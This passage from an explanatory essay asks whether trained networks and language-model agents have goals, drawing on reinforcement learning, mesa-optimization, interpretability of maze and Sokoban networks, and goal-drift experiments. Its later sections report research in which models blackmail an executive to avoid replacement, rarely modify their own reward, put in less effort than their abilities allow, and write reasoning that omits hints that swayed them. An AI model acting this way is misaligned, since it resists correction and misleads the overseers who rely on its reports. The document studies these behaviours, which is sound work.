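*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

and otherwise moves LEFT. The weights start at 0, so at first the robot moves RIGHT half the time. A run ends with a reward of 1 when the robot reaches cell 5, or with a reward of 0 after ten moves. The training program then uses a standard method called REINFORCE. For every move RIGHT, it adds the reward times (1 − *p*) to the weight of the cell where the robot made that move. For every move LEFT, it subtracts the reward times *p*.

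Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and happens to move RIGHT twice. The weights for cells 3 and 4 rise to 0.5, which raises the probability of moving RIGHT from each cell from 50% to 62%. The robot also gets the reward if it moves RIGHT, LEFT, RIGHT and RIGHT. In that case, the weight for cell 3 rises to 1, but the weight for cell 4 stays at 0 because the robot moved once in each direction from there and the changes cancel out. The method strengthens every move made before the reward, including the unnecessary step back.

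After enough runs from all four cells, the robot will almost always move RIGHT. If we then delete the reward function, the robot will still go to cell 5. If we instead change the reward function to favour cell 1, the robot's behaviour won't change unless we start training again. The reward function was operative for the training program, but it is not an operative goal expression of the trained robot.

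The AI researcher Alex Turner made this point about much larger networks in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The AI may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. Many people had assumed that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning would want reward for its own sake, and might seize control of whatever dispenses it. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses to get the reward with the task unfinished rather than finish the task and get no reward.

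*Making the “stance” explicit*, a short essay about Dennett's three stances, describes the mistake Turner has in mind. Training selects for policies that get high reward, which is true from the design stance. But saying that the resulting system wants reward is a claim from the intentional stance, and it needs separate evidence.

Turner limited his argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. A program that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action does use reward to choose. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to Turner, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

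In 2022, Turner also thought that a system early in training would not think about reward, so training could not strengthen such thoughts. He later withdrew this claim for language models, which have read about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. Training could turn their thoughts about reward into a goal. In a follow-up essay, Turner still doubts that this happens without someone intending it. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. But a model could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

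### Mesa-objectives

Even if a network doesn't want reward, it may have learned some other goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) strictly defines what this would involve. A system is an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A training program is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that score high on its objective, called the *base objective*. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the network is called a *mesa-optimizer* and the objective it searches with is its *mesa-objective*.

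By this definition, a network's behaviour doesn't settle whether it has a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The robot with four weights doesn't search either, so it has no mesa-objective. If training had produced a network that worked like the original robot, with a planner and a stored target, it would have one, though an observer might see no difference between its behaviour and that of the four-weight robot.

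Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioral objective*, for the goal that a system's behaviour suggests. They define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that any such method needs assumptions about how the system plans, so the definition is less exact than it sounds. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a brick.

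The mesa-objective matters because it may differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Suppose a training program rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. Reaching doors and reaching red things then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the network may go to a blue door, or it may go past the door to something red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both have done perfectly in training.

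A network that searches might be especially good at reaching the wrong goal, because it can work out a route through mazes it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues concentrate on search for this reason, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. If search isn't necessary, a network could competently pursue the wrong goal without having a mesa-objective.

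### A slot for the goal

A mesa-objective may not be easy to replace, though many arguments about AI assume that it would be. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes this assumption in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their makers' aims in order to gain power later. People tend to imagine an AI as having a *goal slot* and a goal-pursuing engine, which contains its world model, its reasoning and its other abilities. In this picture, if someone changed the goal in the slot, the same engine would immediately start working towards the new one.

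The original five-cell robot is like this, and its goal line is the slot. Carlsmith calls such systems cleanly goal-directed. He doubts that trained networks will be so tidy. Their goal-directedness may be messy, coming from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", in which we can't easily separate goals from abilities and beliefs.

He places people somewhere in between. A person can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, so she has something like a reusable engine. But she may also take a cookie from a jar as she walks past, without having decided to.

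To show how goals and abilities can mix, Carlsmith describes two equally clever and strong applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob has a good reason to do the job well, but he will probably be worse at it than Fred, because he will be distressed and handle the animals more gently. If Bob consisted of an engine with a goal slot, putting "do this job well" in the slot would make him as good as Fred.

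If a network stored its goal in one place, a small change to the weights could give it a new goal and leave its abilities intact. In a network without such a place, training would have to change many habits and patterns of attention before the network could pursue the new goal equally well.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In an essay on the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a network has a slot where it stores its goal. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and people may or may not find it useful to sum them up as a goal. The opposing view, which they call *goal realism*, is that an AI's goals are more basic than its behaviour and explain it.

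They criticize an argument that training will probably produce an AI that schemes. According to this argument, a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for honest reasons. So if we know nothing else, we should expect a schemer. This makes most sense if we imagine that training picks a goal at random and stores it in one place.

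Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks can't learn arithmetic. Researchers have trained networks on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that answers the 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong. The networks still learned to generalise. Training therefore doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit its examples, and we have no reason to think it picks goals at random. Carlsmith answers that he relies on a looser argument: if many goals would lead to scheming, and we don't know which goals training favours, we shouldn't be confident that it will avoid the ones that lead to scheming.

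That exchange is about which goals are likely, and a network could have a slot whichever side is right. Belrose and Pope argue that slots are inefficient. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one and give up shortcuts that work for only one task.

The five-cell robot illustrates both the argument and its weakness. The trained robot needs only four weights to reach cell 5 from anywhere. A table that covered every destination would need 25 entries, one for each combination of destination and current cell. If training only rewards reaching cell 5, 20 of these entries are useless, and nothing would correct them if they were wrong.

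But suppose training rewards a different cell on each run, and the robot receives the number of that cell as an input. It now needs all 25 entries. With 100 cells it would need 10,000, while the planner's text would be barely longer than it is for five. A general search method with a place for the current goal might then be the most compact solution. Critics of Belrose and Pope made a similar argument about compression, though at least one of them doubted that it holds for current networks. They also pointed out that training a network as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts. Evolution, for example, selects whole animals, and they still have separate hearts and livers.

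Nobody has proved any of this for real networks. The argument that a separate slot for the goal would waste resources seems strong for a network that has only ever had one task, but weak for one that has to handle thousands. Carlsmith considers the demand for AI that can do many different things one of the best reasons to expect flexible goal-directedness. Language models get a new task with almost every prompt, so they may well have learned to keep the task separate from the skills they use on it. Such a slot would contain whatever the user has just asked for, not the lasting goal of a schemer.

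Belrose and Pope also have a philosophical argument for putting behaviour first. They say that a system's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, and that a change which never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. But the robot with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses it behaves exactly like the ordinary robot. If a programmer deletes the minus sign in its reward, it will head for the wrong end of the row, which is a practical consequence for anyone who has to maintain it.

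They could answer that editing the code is one of the possible situations. A full description of the robot's behaviour would then include how it responds to every internal change, and it is no longer clear how their view differs from one that looks for goals in the mechanism. They admit that the argument isn't airtight, since a reductionist could identify goals with brain states. When a commenter objected that people will build AI with goals in the ordinary sense, one of them replied that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

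### What is the frog snapping at?

Jerry Fodor thought natural selection faced a problem much like the one with the red doors. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Frogs that aim at flies and frogs that aim at black dots therefore catch the same number of flies and have the same number of offspring. Fodor concluded that selection can't explain why frogs aim at one and not the other, and he considered this a serious objection to Darwin's theory.

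Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog must have one exact goal. Real representations are fuzzy. Evolution only has to produce frogs that do the right thing in situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks. This is much easier than installing a goal with exactly the right content.

This answer works as long as the frog stays in its pond. If someone throws it black pellets, we want to know whether it will eat them, and we can't learn that from its success with flies. The frog may have no exact goal, but its eyes and nerves either can or can't distinguish a pellet from a fly. The same problem comes up with trained networks, because people regularly use them in conditions that differ from their training.

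Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to guessing on new data. Yet their weights were quite similar to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5% on new data. Good performance in training therefore doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, but ordinary training tends to find networks that generalise well. We can't use this tendency to predict what a network will learn if every door in training was red, because "go to doors" and "go to red things" are both sensible patterns to learn.

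### Does everything a network knows have its own feature?

One can look inside a network to find out which pattern it has learned. For each input, a network computes many intermediate values called *activations*. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have found that many recognisable properties of the input, which they call *features*, correspond to *directions*. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations that can be stronger or weaker. For example, one direction may be strong whenever the text is in Arabic. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into a long list of directions, and Anthropic built one that listed 34 million.

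Lewis Smith, who works on these methods at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two hypotheses in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and he thinks the evidence supports it well. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent all or nearly all of their features this way. If that were true, and if people could understand each direction on its own, a long enough list of directions would completely describe a network. Safety researchers could then check the list for dangerous goals.

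Smith doubts the strong hypothesis. He applies Dennett's point about tacit knowledge to networks. A network that plays chess needn't have a feature for how knights move, because several circuits could together produce legal knight moves. Smith also points out that some directions may have a meaning only within the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could understand the counter from the program's inputs and outputs.

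Two of his examples come closer to goals. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, may choose one move over another after searching many moves ahead. The reasons for its choice may then be spread across the whole search. A bacterium is good at spreading its genes, but it does this through many separate behaviours and contains no representation of that goal.

The bacterium is a better example here than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's reasons for a particular move may be tacit, but its search relies on explicit estimates of how good each position is. The original five-cell robot is similar to AlphaZero. Its memory has no line ranking RIGHT above LEFT in cell 3, but it does have a line that states the goal. The robot with four weights is more like the bacterium. It reliably goes to cell 5, yet a complete list of its contents would include no goal.

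Smith concludes that a list of features can be good for finding worrying things inside a network, but not for guaranteeing that there are none. So finding a goal can be informative, as long as someone also checks that the network uses it. If we don't find one, we learn little about what the network will do.

### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

The clearest attempt to find and edit a learned goal used a network much like the one in the story of the red doors. A team led by Lauro Langosco had trained the network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes guided the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

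In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese. That distance helped predict the network's choice even among mazes with the same walking distance. A planner with the cheese as its goal would consider only the walking distance, but the network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

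Mini and colleagues then looked at the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called *channels*. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high at the place corresponding to the cheese. To find out whether the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

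Finally, they redirected the mouse by choosing a place in the maze and setting the corresponding activation in one channel to a high value. Although this changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, the mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored cheese.

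To measure how well the edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the probability the network gave each step of the direct path to the chosen square. On small mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also keep track of the cheese.

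Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and editing them gives partial control over where the mouse goes. But partial control doesn't make them a goal slot. The cheese channels seem to work more like the earlier robot's record of where its charger was, which we could edit to redirect the robot without changing its goal. Editing the channels changes where the network locates the cheese, but the network still looks for cheese. It also keeps its tendency to go to the top-right corner.

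### Plans for pushing boxes

Later experiments found more structure in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. In 2019, Guez and colleagues had designed a type of network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning and plays it very well. They didn't build in a planner or a world model, but the network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move. They took this as a sign that it had learned to plan.

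Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For every square of the board, they used a probe to predict the direction, if any, in which the network would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could also make the network form and carry out a different plan by editing its activations.

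In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same type, using a probe that predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that 59 of the network's 96 channels represent future movements directly, so they can be read without a probe. For example, a channel may be active on exactly those squares from which the network will push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

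Both papers measured how often an edit made the network act accordingly:

| What the researchers edited | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action (2025) | 99.7% |
| Channels for the movements of boxes (2025) | 86.3% |
| Movements of boxes, using a probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Channels for the player's movements (2025) | 53.2% |
| The player's movements, using a probe (2024) | 20.7% |
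| Which box to push next, using a probe (2024) | 15.1% |
| Which target to fill next, using a probe (2024) | 13.2% |

The 2024 figures are for the best case, which counts an edit as successful if the network followed any of the alternatives the researchers tried. The last row is the closest to a goal, and its edits worked least often. The probe for that row was also fairly poor at predicting the next target. Perhaps the network has no separate record of which target comes next, and the order follows from its plan for the boxes.

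Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Some weights start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and others extend each piece one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to improve the network. After they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

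Eight of the network's channels mostly record where the targets are, but as in the maze, this is information about the board rather than the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The targets become something to aim for because the network's weights start paths there and join them to paths from the boxes. So the goal seems largely tacit, even though the plans that serve it are explicit. The researchers found a very good way to change the plan, but nothing like a single place where one could replace "put boxes on targets" with another aim.

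It is also hard to say whether this network is a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which involves comparing several possible plans by their value. In 2024, they looked for a representation of each plan's value, didn't find one, and reported with low confidence that the network doesn't search. Bush and colleagues think it does evaluate its plans, because it drops routes that wouldn't work. The strengths of competing paths might count as scores, but it isn't obvious that they are an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues' definition fits a program like the original five-cell robot much better than it fits this network.

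The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million weights. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids, has more than 10,000 times as many, and their edits to its activations revealed neither a single place where the goal is stored nor a reliable way to change it. The goal was also easier to look for in all these experiments because the target was a place. Researchers who know where the cheese is in a maze can look for activations that change with its location. If a language model had learned to aim at keeping its users happy, they would have no such location to compare its activations with.

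## Do instructions in plain language govern a language model agent?

People who set up a language model to do a task usually write down a goal for it, in addition to whatever it may have learned to aim at in training. A *language model agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model writes. Each call includes a text called the *prompt*, which usually begins with a *system prompt* containing standing instructions from whoever set up the agent. The rest of the prompt contains messages from users, the results of earlier actions and the model's earlier replies. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send the goal every time.

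We can turn the five-cell robot into an agent of this kind:

```
MEMORY
  The robot is in cell 3 of a row of five cells,
  numbered from 1 on the left to 5 on the right.
  Goal: be in cell 5.
```

PROGRAM
  1. Read the position sensor and update the first sentence.
  2. Send the memory to a language model and ask whether
     the robot should move LEFT, move RIGHT or STOP.
  3. Carry out the answer and return to step 1.
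```

The robot again has an explicit goal expression that an inspector can find, read and edit. But a trained network now does the planning, which makes the goal line much more flexible. If the memory records that there is a door next to cell 1, we can change the goal to "be as far from the door as possible" without changing the program. The original planner would have needed new code to handle that goal.

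McDermott's renaming test also gives a different result here. We could rename every symbol in the original robot's program without changing how it moved, because the code gave each symbol its role. If we changed this robot's goal line to "G0034: G0035 5", the language model could no longer reliably follow it. The model has learned from human writing how people use words like "goal", so the English words now help determine what the robot does.

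Other sentences in the prompt can steer a language model too. The separate line that recorded the programmer's wishes had no effect on the robot because no step of its planner used it, but a language model receives everything in the prompt. If we add the sentence "The programmer would prefer cell 2", the robot may go to cell 2 or to cell 5. The program guarantees only that the model receives the goal line. The model's weights determine whether that line is operative, so we have to find out by experiment.

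### The case for goals that people can read

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language model agents are much easier to understand and direct than other AI systems. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program adds the agent's observations to a file, has the model pick out the important and relevant ones, and uses these to get a plan for the day. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

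Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language model agents avoid two problems with training a system to pursue a goal. One is that reward functions are hard to write. Researchers who wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick over instead. With a language agent, they could have written "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", since a model such as GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from turning it over.

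The other problem is that training rewards a means along with its end. Langosco's team trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When later placed in one with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that a language agent with the goal of opening chests would collect only as many keys as it could use.

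They also argue that we can find out what a language agent wants and plans by reading its files, which could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI. They start from Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe if people build AI with human-level general abilities. In one illustration, language agents reduce this to 0.05%, and in a more cautious one to 1.9%.

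Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument requires a language agent's stored sentences to control what it does, but it doesn't require the agent to have real beliefs and desires. They say the program gives these sentences their roles by specifying how the model processes them. In the robot above, the program specifies only that the model receives the sentence, so most of the sentence's role has to come from the model. And if an agent sends the model only selected memories, a goal stored in memory has no effect when it isn't selected.

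Their prediction about keys is mostly right for GPT-OSS-20B, which took a useless key in only 17% of runs in a test by Arghal and colleagues. Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is compatible with the stated goal because both routes were equally good, as with the earlier robot's preference for cell 2 when either cell 2 or cell 4 would do. The 17% of runs in the first test are harder to reconcile with the prediction.

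### What does ChatGPT want?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for an agent's goals in its files, whereas interpretationists like Dennett look at its behaviour as a whole. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took the interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, the system prompt affects what ChatGPT does, but its wording doesn't settle what ChatGPT wants.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, give one reason for ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. A photocopy has meaning only because the original does, and they argue that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human writing in this way. But a model can also invent a name for something new, and that name has no earlier use to inherit meaning from. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions,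 these could explain how the name refers to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both the internal workings of language models and their dispositions to act, and argue that the models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

An interpretationist still has to decide which desires fit best. Suppose ChatGPT writes a poem for one person and repairs a spreadsheet for another. We could say that it wanted first to write a poem and then to repair a spreadsheet, or that it wanted to help both times and the prompts only gave it different beliefs about what would help. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay applying Dennett's idea to these models, says that a model's goal depends on its current task, but in a broader sense its goal is to model text. A commenter preferred the design stance, with the training process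 as the designer.

These descriptions predict the same behaviour when the written goal agrees with the wishes of the people in the conversation. To choose between the descriptions, we need cases in which the goal and the wishes conflict.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, created such a conflict in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave a model the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. The model then bought and sold shares for many simulated quarters. Meanwhile it received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. For example, a model with the emissions goal might get complaints about the fund's poor returns.

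The researchers called any departure from the original goal *goal drift*. To measure it, they compared each run under pressure with one without it. If the model put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with pressure, the drift score was 0.2. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to maximise profits. When the researchers added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other consideration, drift fell significantly for every model and both goals.

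The high scores don't clearly show a model abandoning its goal. A human manager told to maximise profits might also change course if the fund's stakeholders wrote to her about poisoned groundwater, and only the longer prompt specified what to do about such messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the more capable models, scored above 0.9 with the short profit prompt, and the longer prompts changed their scores proportionally more than those of the other two models. This suggests that they were sensitive to the exact wording of their instructions.

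The pressure worked best when it appealed to qualities that companies train into their models. An email explaining how the fund could help pensioners by changing its strategy caused more drift than a blunt demand. This fits the view that a model wants to be helpful and treats its instructions as evidence of how to help. It also fits the simpler explanation that training made the model responsive to requests for help, whether or not we call this a desire.

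In another experiment, the prompt gave the models the goal of minimising emissions but told them to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. They then had to switch by themselves. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Its only mistake was sometimes failing to sell all the shares left over from the first phase.

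Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. When they replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They suspect models imitate the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive.

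The original five-cell robot could not drift this way, because its planner had no record of past moves. If we kept one in the language model version, 50 entries reading LEFT might make another LEFT more likely, whatever the goal line contained.

### Changing the goal halfway through

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with models from 2025. They used a prompt that required profit and explicitly covered shares the fund already held. During 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift. This is good evidence that a clearly written goal can govern a modern agent, at least where the right action is easy to identify.

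The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, then gave the whole record to another model without changing the goal. Some models continued to depart from the goal, although they had kept to it when they managed the fund from the start.

The researchers also performed the intervention that we used on the robot. They let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. No message announced the change. They counted the new goal as adopted if the model's investments over the next ten quarters clearly followed it. In a separate test, they left the system prompt alone and added a user's message that asked for the opposite goal. The table summarises the results:

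| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After an edit to the system prompt | If a user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt every time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tends to drift | Keeps to the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
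| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Recognises the goal but pursues it imperfectly | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt more than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps to the old goal | Mostly follows the system prompt |

By the editing test, the goal in the system prompt was operative for the GPT and Gemini models but, at least at that point in the run, not for Qwen3 or for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether these two had missed the change or had kept to the old goal because of what had happened earlier in the run.

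After the edit, the trading agent's prompt still contained 15 quarters of its own decisions, all in pursuit of profit, which were effectively a second record of the old goal. In the original robot, only the goal line contained the destination. The trading agent is a little like the robot that copies its goal line at startup and then uses the copy. Someone who wants to be sure of redirecting a language model agent should probably restart it with an empty history.

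Models that followed the system prompt in one test didn't always follow it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably adopted the edited goal but sided with the user when the user and the system prompt conflicted. Qwen3 sided with the system prompt in that conflict but didn't reliably adopt the edited goal. So the network determines which of several sentences works as the goal expression, and this can depend on who appears to have written them and what else is in the prompt.

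Some edits only partly worked. In one test, GPT-4o mini reduced emissions for 32 quarters, as the prompt required, and was then supposed to switch to profit. Ten quarters later, other models took over, and most recognised that profit was now the goal. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the old environmental ones, though the prompt required them to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the entire portfolio within ten quarters.

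GPT-5-mini had trouble returning to the goal when the prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included shares the fund already held. When the prompt did say so, the model returned to the goal every time. At least some of this model's apparent drift was therefore probably uncertainty about what the instruction covered.

Menon and colleagues also tried an emergency room setting, where the prompt instructed the models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the models received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. The researchers measured drift as the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs that could have been. Most of the newer models stuck to the instruction, and most also recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The written goal seems to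 have had a great deal of control here, since one might have expected the models' training to make them put the sickest first.

### Goals that the prompt does not contain

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for behaviour that a stated goal couldn't explain. They gave 16 models from several companies harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In some versions of the test, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, and in others the company was about to replace the model. Under either condition, many of the models sometimes took harmful steps against the company, such as blackmailing an executive. The models behaved properly when there was no conflict and no planned replacement.

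In one version, the replacement would have pursued the same goal as the model it replaced. The goal in the prompt therefore gave the model little reason to resist being replaced, but some models still used blackmail. Explicitly telling models not to do such things made this behavior less common but did not eliminate it.

These were artificial situations that left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the results do show that the goal in the prompt isn't enough to predict everything an agent will do for or against it. Behavior that the goal doesn't explain may come from a lasting desire to survive, or from patterns in the stories about AI in the models' training data, and removing the goal from the prompt would remove neither.

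### How hard does the agent try?

An agent can also have the right goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

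One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could build a 17 cm tower if it made full use of its abilities, but it builds one of 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that can't measure accurately may still score 1 if it does the best it can.

To choose well, a model had to measure the blocks, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is typically off by only 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked the models only to estimate a block's height, which showed how accurate they could be. They then simulated how high a tower each model would have built with estimates that accurate.

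Most of the eight models fell short of their full abilities on at least some tasks, although no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

Everitt and colleagues describe this as an unwillingness to use a capability. But coordinating several steps may be a separate ability that testing each step alone would not measure, in which case some of the shortfall is a lack of skill rather than motivation. Either way, the models built towers because the prompt asked for them, but the prompt had much less influence on how carefully they built them.

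### Does written reasoning report the reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an inspector can read the model's stated reasons for each action as well as its goal. This would be very useful if the stated reasons included everything that influenced the action.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which language models' written reasoning didn't always determine their answers. The researchers biased their questions, for example by mentioning that they thought the answer was B. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude sometimes chose the suggested answer and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because GPT-4 didn't do this when they tried similar questions, and because they thought that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts.

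Neither reply has held up well. The emails in the investment experiments are biased prompts of this kind, and an agent that reads real email will receive others. Newer models can also leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

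The reasoning can still affect what a model does. Before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about its next move in the grid, Arghal and colleagues could read a broad map and a plan several moves long from its internal activity. Afterwards, the activity was more narrowly about the next move, and the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. But the written reasoning may still omit other things that contributed to the decision.

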